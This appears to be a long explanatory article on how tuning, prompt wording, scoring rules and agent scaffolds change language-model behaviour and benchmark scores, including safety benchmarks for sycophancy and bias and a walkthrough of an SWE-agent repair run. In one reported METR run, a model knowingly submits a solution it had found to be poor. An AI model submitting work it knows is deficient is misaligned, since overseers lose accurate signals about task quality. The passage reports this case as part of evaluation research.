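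They subtracted the log probability of the wrong label from that of the right one, and recorded how much this margin changed between the first and fourth appearance. It rose by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model, however many words came in between. In the tuned models, the change ranged from a rise of 3.8 to a fall of 4.1, and the benefit usually shrank as the distance grew. A fall means the right label became less probable relative to the wrong one, though the model may still have chosen it. Like the tuned models, human volunteers benefited less from repetition at longer distances, but it never made them worse.

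The falls occurred in only two tuned models, Mistral and the largest Qwen2.5. In a second experiment, which used sentence completion, repetition helped every model but helped the tuned ones less. The tuned models also received their prompts in a chat template, so the difference doesn't come purely from their parameters. Llama 3 showed the same pattern with three different wordings, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing.

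### What changes inside the model

Attention heads are the parts of a model that let it draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Ren and Wang switched off the ten heads most closely associated with the repetition effect. In the Llama 3 base model, the rise in the margin shrank from 6.9 to 2.6, while switching off ten random heads left it at 6.1. In the tuned model, the rise barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. Most tuned models still directed extra attention to earlier appearances of the word, but the amount no longer predicted how much repetition helped. Tuning seems to preserve the retrieval but change how later processing uses it.

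Ren and Wang also describe a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that tuned attention heads pick up relationships involving the verbs in instructions. It also found that in the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's internal values, tuning rotates representations towards the kinds of task users set. These internal changes suggest that tuning alters more than format.

Grammar appears more stable. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the subject, such as "I" and "he", then copied one attention head's output from the first run into the second. If this made the verb form that matches the first subject more likely, the head contributed to agreement. Repeating this for every head shows which ones contribute to agreement in each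 language.

In five pairs of base and tuned models, tuning did not consistently change how similar these maps were across languages. Gidi and colleagues conclude that tuning does not substantially reorganise the mechanism. But their test is indirect, because it compares languages within each model and doesn't compare a base model's map with its tuned version's. Tuning could have moved the mechanism to other heads in every language without changing the similarity between languages.

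The two sets of findings are compatible. Web pages and good responses both need correct verb endings, so there is little reason for tuning to change how a model produces them. There is more reason for it to change repetition, because a base model often predicts text well by copying an earlier pattern, but an assistant that keeps repeating itself is a poor one.

### When a base model is the better tool

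A base model suits an editor that suggests code in the middle of a file, since there is no instruction to follow and surplus text is a nuisance. It also suits a system that passes doubtful multiple-choice answers to a person, because its probabilities are a better guide to which answers are doubtful than a tuned model's, although base models were about 4 to 5 points less accurate in the MMLU tests. Ren and Wang also cite Cuconasu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that base models did better than tuned ones at answering questions from retrieved documents.

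There is less reason to use a base model for random draws, even though tuning did some of the clearest harm there. Llama-3.1-8B's base version missed the target proportions by 0.19 on average when it made one draw at a time, while the tuned version missed by 0.06 when asked for a list of 20. A developer can therefore have the tuned model describe the probabilities and use an ordinary random number generator to make the draws.

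For work that starts with a request, the tuned model's advantages usually matter more. The tuned model was more accurate in all six MMLU pairs, and tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder's scores by 3 to 28 points on writing code from a description. Someone who asks for a single function loses nothing if the model would write the same one every time, as long as it works.

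## How much does the wording and format of a test change the score?

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores. Meta reported 78.6% for its base model Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave it 60.2%. Both prompts contained 25 solved examples. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues explain in *OLMES* (2024) that the scores differed because the testers used different methods to turn the model's output into an answer.

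### One question, three ways to score it

One of the questions that Gu and colleagues use as an example asks which material makes up most of Earth's core: basalt, iron, magma or quartz. A tester can get an answer from a model in three ways:

- Full-answer likelihood: the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". A program calculates the probability the model gives to each of the four answers as a continuation and picks the highest.
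- Letter likelihood: the prompt lists the answers as A to D, and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters.
- Generated text: the model writes a reply to the lettered question, and a small program called a parser searches the reply for its choice.

The table shows, with invented probabilities, how a base model and a tuned model could do if both had learned the fact.

| Scoring method | Base model | Tuned model |
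|---|---|---|
| Full-answer likelihood | "iron" 20%, "magma" 8%: right | "iron" 0.1%, "magma" 0.2%: wrong |
| Letter likelihood | A 30%, B 24%, C 26%, D 18%: wrong | B 97%: right |
| Generated text | Writes another quiz question: no answer found | "The answer is B.": right |

The base model fails when scored on letters because it hasn't learned to connect an answer with its label. The tuned model would normally start its reply with a letter or a full sentence, so it gives every bare answer a tiny probability, and the ranking of those probabilities means little. It could also fail the third test if it replied "mostly iron, with some nickel" and the parser accepted only letters. Even so, scoring generated text seems better for tuned models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work in which tuned models' scores varied less with small changes to the test when a parser read the reply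 than when a program compared first-token probabilities.

Full-answer scoring needs a further rule, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5 per token, its total is 0.25, and it loses to a one-token answer with 0.3. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens reverses the result, with −0.69 for the longer answer and −1.20 for the shorter one. Some testers divide by the number of characters instead. Another rule compares an answer's probability with and without the question:

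score = ln( P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:") )

This rule helps with unusual phrases. "Whirlpool bath" is less likely than "bathtub" in almost any text, but if the question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "bathtub" only 10 times as likely, the rule picks "whirlpool bath".

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ten benchmarks, scoring each by the likelihood of the answer letter and by the likelihood of the full answer. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with full answers. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full answers. Full-answer scoring also missed most of the progress between two generations of models, putting Llama 3 8B less than a point ahead of Llama 2 13B, while letter scoring put it 11 points ahead. A model can learn to use letters partway through pre-training,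 as a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did on MMLU after about 400 billion tokens. Before that point, a chance score with letters is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

The better format also depends on the question. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without giving them solved examples. The table gives average accuracy on six of their eight benchmarks.

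| Benchmark | Task | Letters | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | Continue a description | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | Complete a practical instruction | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a gap in a sentence | 58.1 | 65.6 |

A question such as "Which of the following is renewable?" makes little sense without the options. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, which is what pre-training teaches, and when the models had to answer with a letter, they scored only 9 points above chance. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps between formats but often didn't close them.

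Full-answer scores also depend on how the test's writer phrased each answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores several paraphrases of each answer and keeps the most probable one. This narrowed the gap between models' English and Spanish scores, including for models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, so part of that gap came from phrasing.

### Spacing, separators and paraphrases

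Scores can also change when the scoring method stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) changed only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Its best-known result, a 76-point difference between two equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, is an extreme case. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, GPT-3.5's results varied by up to 56 points on one task, but the median variation across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

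Prompt format still affected scores in larger models, with more solved examples and after instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so using the same prompt for every model can favour one by accident. In a later test of 20 models on 39 tasks, described in the review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. Paraphrasing the questions themselves had a smaller effect in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), lowering the ARC scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points.

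Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much larger effects from wording. They had one model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times per problem, and another model check that the answer stayed the same. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% of them in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

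A problem counts toward Phi-4's 38.2% only if the model gets it right in all of about 20 attempts, so the figure isn't what Phi-4 would score with an unlucky prompt. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 21 versions right for only 34% of problems. Thakur and colleagues also conclude that strong models depend most on wording, since they lose more correct answers than they gain. Much of that imbalance comes from their high starting scores, because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

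Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write and check the rewordings and grade the answers, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. They have not compared the checks with human judgement. The results are still good evidence that a correct answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer to another, but weaker evidence that average scores are badly wrong.

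Changing only the instructions around a question makes little difference to some newer models' scores. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, on the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and a third allowed only a letter as the reply. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% with these prompts.

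When scores are that high, a prompt can lower them much more than it can raise them. Two small models in the same study scored between 56 and 64%, well below the ceiling, and their scores moved by at most 1.5 points across prompts. One of them had ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% on a separate set of only 77 questions, but this apparent strong sensitivity to the prompt disappeared on the larger set, so small tests can easily exaggerate the effect of wording.

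### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, has often helped. The prompt either includes worked solutions as examples or adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". This helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Suppose Anna has 12 eggs, uses 5 and drops 2. If the model must immediately say how many remain, it has to do both subtractions before writing its first token. If it first writes "12 − 5 = 7", it can read the 7 when it works out the next step.

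Ku's short history of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning steps, describes large gains on reasoning tasks and further gains from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Developers later trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write these steps without being asked.

For models trained this way, the prompt now adds little to the score. The expert prompt in Ku's study, which called for step-by-step analysis, left DeepSeek-R1 at 97.7% and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98.6% to 97.8%. Taking the most common of five answers didn't help meaningfully either. Gringras tried a step-by-step prompt on 200 questions with five models from early 2026, and the change in score ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.5.

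Reasoning still affects the score. Users can switch off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and Ku found that doing so lowered scores by up to 8 points, a large loss for models that otherwise miss only one or two questions in a hundred. Much of what a prompt used to achieve now depends on this setting, so testers need to report it.

Tests of prompt wording can easily mix the effect of phrasing with the effect of letting the model write more before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five versions of a multiple-choice prompt. The basic version asks for only a letter, while another asks for step-by-step reasoning and allows up to 256 tokens. A higher score on the reasoning version wouldn't show that the model is sensitive to phrasing, because the model also had more tokens for reasoning.

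### Safety Under Scaffolding

Gringras studied how running a model inside a scaffold, the software that builds a model's input and handles its output, affects its safety scores. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

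They answered 2,617 items from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed. These three are multiple-choice. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered in four configurations:

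- Direct: a single call to the model.
- ReAct: a loop in which the model reasons and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt.
- Multi-agent: the same model, with different instructions, criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the item into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

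Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy items. The average share of safe responses was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

The 7.3-point loss from map-reduce is an average of very different results. The TruthfulQA score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, while the refusal benchmark improved by 8.4 points. Across all the benchmarks, Opus and DeepSeek lost about 15 points each, while Llama and Gemini gained slightly. On sycophancy, the share of independent answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama, so the average barely moved.

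A possible cause is that the calls that answered sub-questions rarely received the answer options. In the records of individual calls, markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the sub-question calls. The final call received the options again, but it worked from answers to questions that had become open-ended.

Gringras then measured the effect of answer format separately by giving five of the models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, which produced 4,400 responses.

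| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options raised the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and lowered the MMLU score. It also changed which model did best on sycophancy. Opus rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, overtaking GPT-5.2, which rose from 57.1% to 60.0%.

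These differences reflect the grading as well as the models' behaviour, because a parser graded the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the open-ended ones. A lenient grading model alone probably can't explain the pattern, since MMLU scores moved in the opposite direction, but it could have been more lenient on some benchmarks than on others. Some MMLU questions also made little sense without their options. With direct calls, leaving out three such questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

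*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post by Gringras about the same study, reported different BBQ figures, with a multiple-choice score of 83.0% and a gap of 16.2 points. The post called the format experiment confirmatory, but the October version of the paper calls it exploratory because Gringras designed it after seeing the map-reduce results.

### What remains when the format stays the same

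In the format experiment, Gringras also tried a simpler scaffold in which three calls each saw the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. With multiple-choice items, it got 772 of 1,100 right, the same number as direct calls. With open-ended items, it got 837 right, compared with 843 for direct calls. Using several calls therefore made almost no difference on average when each one saw the full question.

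A more direct test put the answer options back into the original map-reduce scaffold, using 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 85.4% to 68.1%. Restoring the options raised it to 78.4%, which recovered about 60% of the loss but left the share 7 points below where it started. Opus recovered almost completely, but Llama didn't improve at all. These results only approximate how much of the loss came from removing the options, because the new prompts also told the model to consider them.

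The scaffold's instructions can also change the score. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only how forcefully the prompts asked the model to look for bias. Neutral prompts changed every model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points compared with direct answers. The most forceful prompts lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, largely because models began answering "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. Similar prompts about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

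The way unreadable answers were scored also affected the results. With ReAct, Gemini's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 1.6 points if Gringras counted these answers as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points if they were left out. A faulty parser had earlier produced a false gap of 48 points on the questions about AI.

Overall, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The scaffold figure averages over two nearly neutral scaffolds and over models whose scores moved in opposite directions, so it is little reassurance to a developer who plans to use map-reduce with Opus. Opus also helped build the testing software, but map-reduce still lowers scores by 5.6 points when Opus's results are excluded. The scaffolds were simple and had no access to outside information, so the study is weak evidence about agents that search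 the web or run code.

### Standard protocols

OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, fixes many of these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It prescribes the exact prompt, five hand-picked solved examples and a length rule for each benchmark. It also specifies a space before each answer letter, because the letter in the list and the letter in the answer may otherwise be different tokens. Testers run both the letter and full-answer versions and report the higher score. The Allen Institute followed these rules for its own models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

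Taking the higher score lets a tester compare weak and strong base models without penalising the weak ones for being unable to use answer letters. But two scores in the same column may then come from different versions of the test. A fixed prompt makes results repeatable, but it can still favour some models because the best format varies between them. Gu and colleagues found that small changes to their prompts and examples had little effect, but they expect larger differences with less natural prompts.

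The 2024 standard doesn't cover chat models, chain-of-thought prompting or tasks with free-form answers, and these leave more decisions to the tester. In late 2024, for example, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all ran GSM8K on the same model with eight solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, but got different results. According to Gringras's post, they traced the discrepancy to how they parsed the answers and how many tokens they allowed.

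*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers publish the exact template, sampling settings, item order, number of prompt variants and method of combining the results. Gringras recommends reporting multiple-choice and open-ended scores side by side. Either practice would make a score easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide which prompt and format best match the intended use.

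## What is a scaffold, and what does each part of it do?

A scaffold writes the model's inputs during a run and carries out the actions the model proposes. For an exam question, a standard protocol can set the whole prompt in advance, because the model reads it once and answers once. Repairing a fault in a large program takes many steps, and what the model needs to read at each step depends on the result of the previous one. Many developers call the scaffold a harness, a term also used in OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's programming tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as a pair, the model and its harness.

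### One repair in ten turns

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes complete records of several runs of its scaffold on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. A repair counts if the project's tests pass afterwards. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo worked on a report from Requests, a library for fetching web pages. A user had reported that the library turned the request method b'GET', which is raw bytes, into the text "b'GET'", including the b and the inner quotation marks, which caused a "404 Not Found" error.

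The scaffold first built an input that described the available commands and the required reply format, followed by the problem report and some tips. Each reply from the model had to contain a short discussion and exactly one command. The scaffold extracted the command, ran it in an isolated copy of the project, added the output to the record and called the model again.

| Turn | What the model did | What came back |
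|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for a file named sessions.py | Two matches, one of them in a build folder |
| 2 | Opened the other one | Lines 1 to 100 of 671 |
| 3 | Searched the file for the faulty function call | Matches on lines 16 and 428 |
| 4 | Jumped to line 428 | The code around that line |
| 5 | Replaced line 428 with four lines that decode bytes first | The updated file |
| 6 | Created a file for a test script | An empty file |
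| 7 | Wrote a script that sends a request with b'GET' | The finished script |
| 8 | Ran the script | Status code 200, meaning success |
| 9 | Deleted the script | No output |
| 10 | Submitted the work | The final patch |

The patch passed the project's tests. The Requests developers had fixed the same fault by calling a conversion function already in the library. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own conversion, although the existing function's name was on line 21 of the file it had opened. The tips included an instruction to reproduce the fault first, but the model ran its test script only after changing the code, so the script never showed the original fault.

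### The loop in symbols

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe each step of such a run with a formula:

a_t ~ π( · | c(s_t) )

Here s_t is the state at step t, which is everything the scaffold has on record, including earlier replies, command outputs and any saved notes. The function c selects and formats the part of that record that the model sees. The model, π, gives a probability to every possible reply, and the action a_t is drawn from those probabilities. Running the action produces an output, o_t, and the scaffold updates the record by a rule of its own:

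s_{t+1} = C(s_t, a_t, o_t)

The model's parameters appear only in π, while c and C belong to the scaffold. An ordinary prompt is the special case with one step, where c is the prompt template.

SWE-agent's c keeps the last five outputs in full and replaces each older one with a line giving the number of lines omitted. By this rule, the input for turn 8 of the Requests run contained the instructions, the report, all seven earlier replies and the outputs of turns 3 to 7. It no longer included the listing that showed the existing conversion function on line 21, so the model would have had to reopen the file to notice that function.

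Zhang, Xu and colleagues also define three measures of how well a scaffold controls a run. A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows. Context drift is how far the content of the model's input at step t has diverged from the content at the start. Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. They argue that all three are properties of the scaffold and that a better model can't prevent drift.

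SWE-agent keeps the model's discussions after removing old outputs, so a model that writes down an important line number can still read it thirty turns later. Control lag starts when the scaffold detects a fault, so it leaves out faults the scaffold never detects. Stability is hard to measure because nobody knows, halfway through a repair, how far the code is from a correct version.

### What each part prevents

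**Tool descriptions.** To use a tool properly, a model needs its input to explain the tool's name, its arguments and what it does. Standard shell commands can have dozens of options, and Yang and colleagues found that models often got them wrong. They wrote simpler commands that have few options and work together. For example, the file viewer numbers every line and the editor takes line numbers, so the model doesn't have to count lines. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns only a request for a narrower search. An earlier design showed matches one at a time, as editors for people do. With that design, GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match until it reached its cost limit or filled its context window, and it solved fewer tasks than with no search tool at all.

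**Error messages.** In SWE-agent, a program checks every edit for errors such as bad indentation or undefined names. If it finds one, the scaffold undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the attempted version and the original. When the developers left out the attempted version, the model was more likely to repeat the same faulty edit. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of runs. An attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Some of that drop is probably because the edits that fail are harder, rather than because the first mistake confuses the model.

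The check also rejects sensible edits made in the wrong order. For example, to remove an argument from a function, the model has to delete every use of the argument first or make all the changes in one edit.

Tools can fail too. In another of the published runs, the model searched a project for "--notes", but the search tool passed the term on in a way that made the underlying program read it as an option and return an error. The model wrote that it would put the term in quotation marks, but it sent exactly the same command and got the same error. It then searched for "notes" and found the file, having lost two turns to a fault in the scaffold.

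**Retries.** If a reply contains no command, or more than one, SWE-agent sends a reminder of the format and asks again. After a valid reply, it removes the malformed one from the conversation history so that the model has fewer bad examples to imitate. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, handles most errors by adding the error message to the conversation. For example, if the model opens an interactive text editor, the command hangs until a 30-second limit stops it, and the agent adds a timeout message. Retries can also handle faults unrelated to the model's behaviour. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, added retries for requests to the model that timed out, because a network fault could otherwise count as a failed task.

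**Context management.** Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once, and the loop fills it quickly. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth input is about 50,000 tokens, and all fifty inputs total about 1.3 million. Keeping only the last five tool outputs reduces that total to about 240,000, not counting the instructions and the model's replies. It also removes outdated copies of files that the model has since edited.

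Shortening the record can also increase computation. Providers can reuse earlier computation when a new input begins exactly like the last one, but changing an old output breaks the match. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex loop has strategies both for managing context and for avoiding this loss. Developers haven't settled on one method of shortening. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 programming scaffolds and found seven different strategies, while their editing formats and broad types of tool varied much less.

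**Checking results.** A model may submit the first repair that looks plausible. SWE-agent leaves most of the checking to the model and encourages it with tips. In the Requests run, those tips led to a test, but it came too late. A stricter scaffold could refuse a submission until a test has failed on the old code and passed on the new. It would need another rule for tasks where no such test is possible.

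**Budgets.** A limit on steps, tokens or money stops a run that is making no progress. SWE-agent allowed $4 per task and automatically submitted any existing edits when that ran out. GPT-4 Turbo finished before reaching the limit in 93% of its successful runs, compared with 69% of all runs, so Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would add little. That was a reasonable conclusion for a 2024 model that rarely recovered from a bad start, but it doesn't apply to models that can work productively for longer. METR gave GPT-5 16 million tokens per task and added messages showing how many remained, so that the model could plan its work within the limit.

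### Six designs

The simplest common design is ReAct, in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. SWE-agent uses the same loop with purpose-built tools. The other designs in the table differ from ReAct in their tools, the order of the work or the number of model calls per action.

| Design | What determines the next step | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
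| ReAct | The model, after each result | One thought and one action per turn |
| SWE-agent | The model, after each result | Special tools for viewing, searching and editing files |
| mini-SWE-agent | The model, after each result | Only a shell, and a record that is never shortened |
| Agentless | A fixed program | Locates the fault, repairs it, then validates the repair |
| Planner and executor | A plan written in advance | Separate calls for planning and for doing the work |
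| Triframe | A vote among model calls | Several proposals for every action |

The team behind SWE-agent later built mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. Its developers write on PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page that they heavily emphasized special tools in 2024, but that more capable models no longer needed many of them. Each command runs in a fresh shell, so a change of folder does not carry over to the next turn. Lieret and colleagues found that this hardly hinders the model and suspect it may even help, because the model has to write out full file paths.

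SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent as the shared scaffold for a separate leaderboard meant to compare models fairly. A shared scaffold, like a fixed prompt, can still favour some models. This one can favour models that are good at shell commands over those that rely on a dedicated editing tool.

Agentless has no open-ended loop. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), the scaffold always goes through the same three stages, so the model can't stray from the task or use up its budget on endless searches. This makes it less flexible, because if validation suggests that the fault is in a different file, the model can go back only if the programmer provided for it. As a compromise, RepairAgent lets the model choose its actions but limits the tools available at each stage.

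Planning is meant to keep a long task on course as the record grows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a simple main loop that can start additional agents to search the code or plan the next steps, and its instructions tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. But a plan can also make a model less willing to change course. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found out only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests it may have been reluctant to undo items it had already ticked off.

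METR's Triframe uses more computation for each action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Only the highest-rated action runs. With one advisor, three actors and three raters, a ten-turn repair would take 70 model calls instead of 10. Comparing proposals can stop a bad command before it does damage, but the raters may miss the actors' mistakes, particularly if the same model fills both roles. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds.

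### Several attempts and one answer

A scaffold can also let the model attempt the whole task several times and submit one of the results. This can often improve performance. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same 300 tasks, the overall score changed little, but which tasks it solved could change considerably between runs.

One way to choose is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. With five independent attempts, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

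10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its success rate to 32%. With more than two possible answers, voting can still help below 50%, as long as the wrong attempts don't agree. Voting is of little use for code, because two correct patches seldom match exactly.

The alternative is a verifier, which may be a set of tests or another model that reviews each attempt. The scaffold submits the first attempt the verifier accepts, or the last attempt if it accepts none. With a perfect verifier, the scaffold succeeds whenever any attempt is correct, so with five attempts at 40% each, the success rate is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Real verifiers make mistakes, and the table includes one that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones.

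| One attempt | Majority of 5 | 5 with a perfect verifier | 5 with the fallible verifier | Fallible verifier, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 72% | 75% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% | 14% | 19% |

The last column is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. At a 40% success rate it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, and extra attempts cannot raise it. On the hardest tasks, wrong attempts are so common that most of what the verifier accepts is wrong. Pass@k is the success rate with a perfect verifier, so it can be far above what a working system would achieve with the same model and number of attempts.

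These figures assume that both the attempts and the verifier's mistakes are independent. But tests that miss a particular fault will miss it in every attempt that contains it.

### Why the model has to be trained for the loop

A base model would handle the loop badly because it predicts how a record continues. After the command in the first turn of the Requests run, the most likely continuation is the command's output, so the model could invent the search results and then try to repair a file that doesn't exist.

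Tuning on tool use changes this, because the model learns from the end marker after each command to stop and wait for the real output. Reinforcement learning can then reward a whole run if the tests pass. This lets the model practise choosing searches and recovering from its own mistakes, which tidy demonstrations rarely include.

A scaffold can enforce some of this without training, for example by cutting off everything after the first command. The difficulty is reliability over many turns. SWE-agent ends a run after three malformed replies in a row. If a model gets the format right 70% of the time, independently on each try, it fails three times in a row on 2.7% of turns and has a 25% chance of completing 50 turns. At 98%, it almost always completes them. Retries can therefore make up for occasional formatting errors, but they can't replace training.

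The direct evidence for this argument is not clear-cut. In 2024, Yang and colleagues also tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder and found that they performed poorly as agents, but Llama 3 could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, which would have hurt its performance even with perfect formatting. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself. This fits with mini-SWE-agent's success using only a shell, although the models behind that success had also improved in other ways.

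Training can also fit a model to one kind of scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent's developers recommend their scaffold for fine-tuning partly because a model trained in a more elaborate one may depend on its details. METR saw a related problem when it ran GPT-5 in Codex, which people normally use interactively. At the end of many fully automated runs, the model wrote a short report and offered to save the changes if the user wanted, though no user was there to reply.

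## How much does the score of one model change with its scaffold?

The direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and compare the success rates. Researchers have done this many times since late 2025, and the gaps they found range from less than one point to more than 30.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, which typically have to search the web, read files and combine what they find. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, all with extended reasoning switched off, on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

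Each model answered every question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, one model call wrote a plan, another carried it out, and a third reviewed the answer and could ask for more work. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

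The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2. Where there are two figures, the first counts runs that ended in a particular software fault as wrong, and the second leaves them out.

| Model | ReAct | Plan, act, review | Plan, then act | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 → 50.7 | 22.5 → 24.5 | 20.2 → 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 → 74.4 | 59.7 → 71.0 | 9.7 → 22.1 |
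| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 → 83.7 | 65.5 → 82.4 | 14.0 → 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

The gap for Opus is 14 or 28 points, depending on how one treats the runs ended by a software fault. The fault occurred when Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the company's own software library couldn't read. It ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic models and none in the ReAct scaffold, so it lowered scores only in the other two scaffolds. The gap is 14 points if all the lost Opus runs would have failed anyway, and 31 if all of them would have succeeded.

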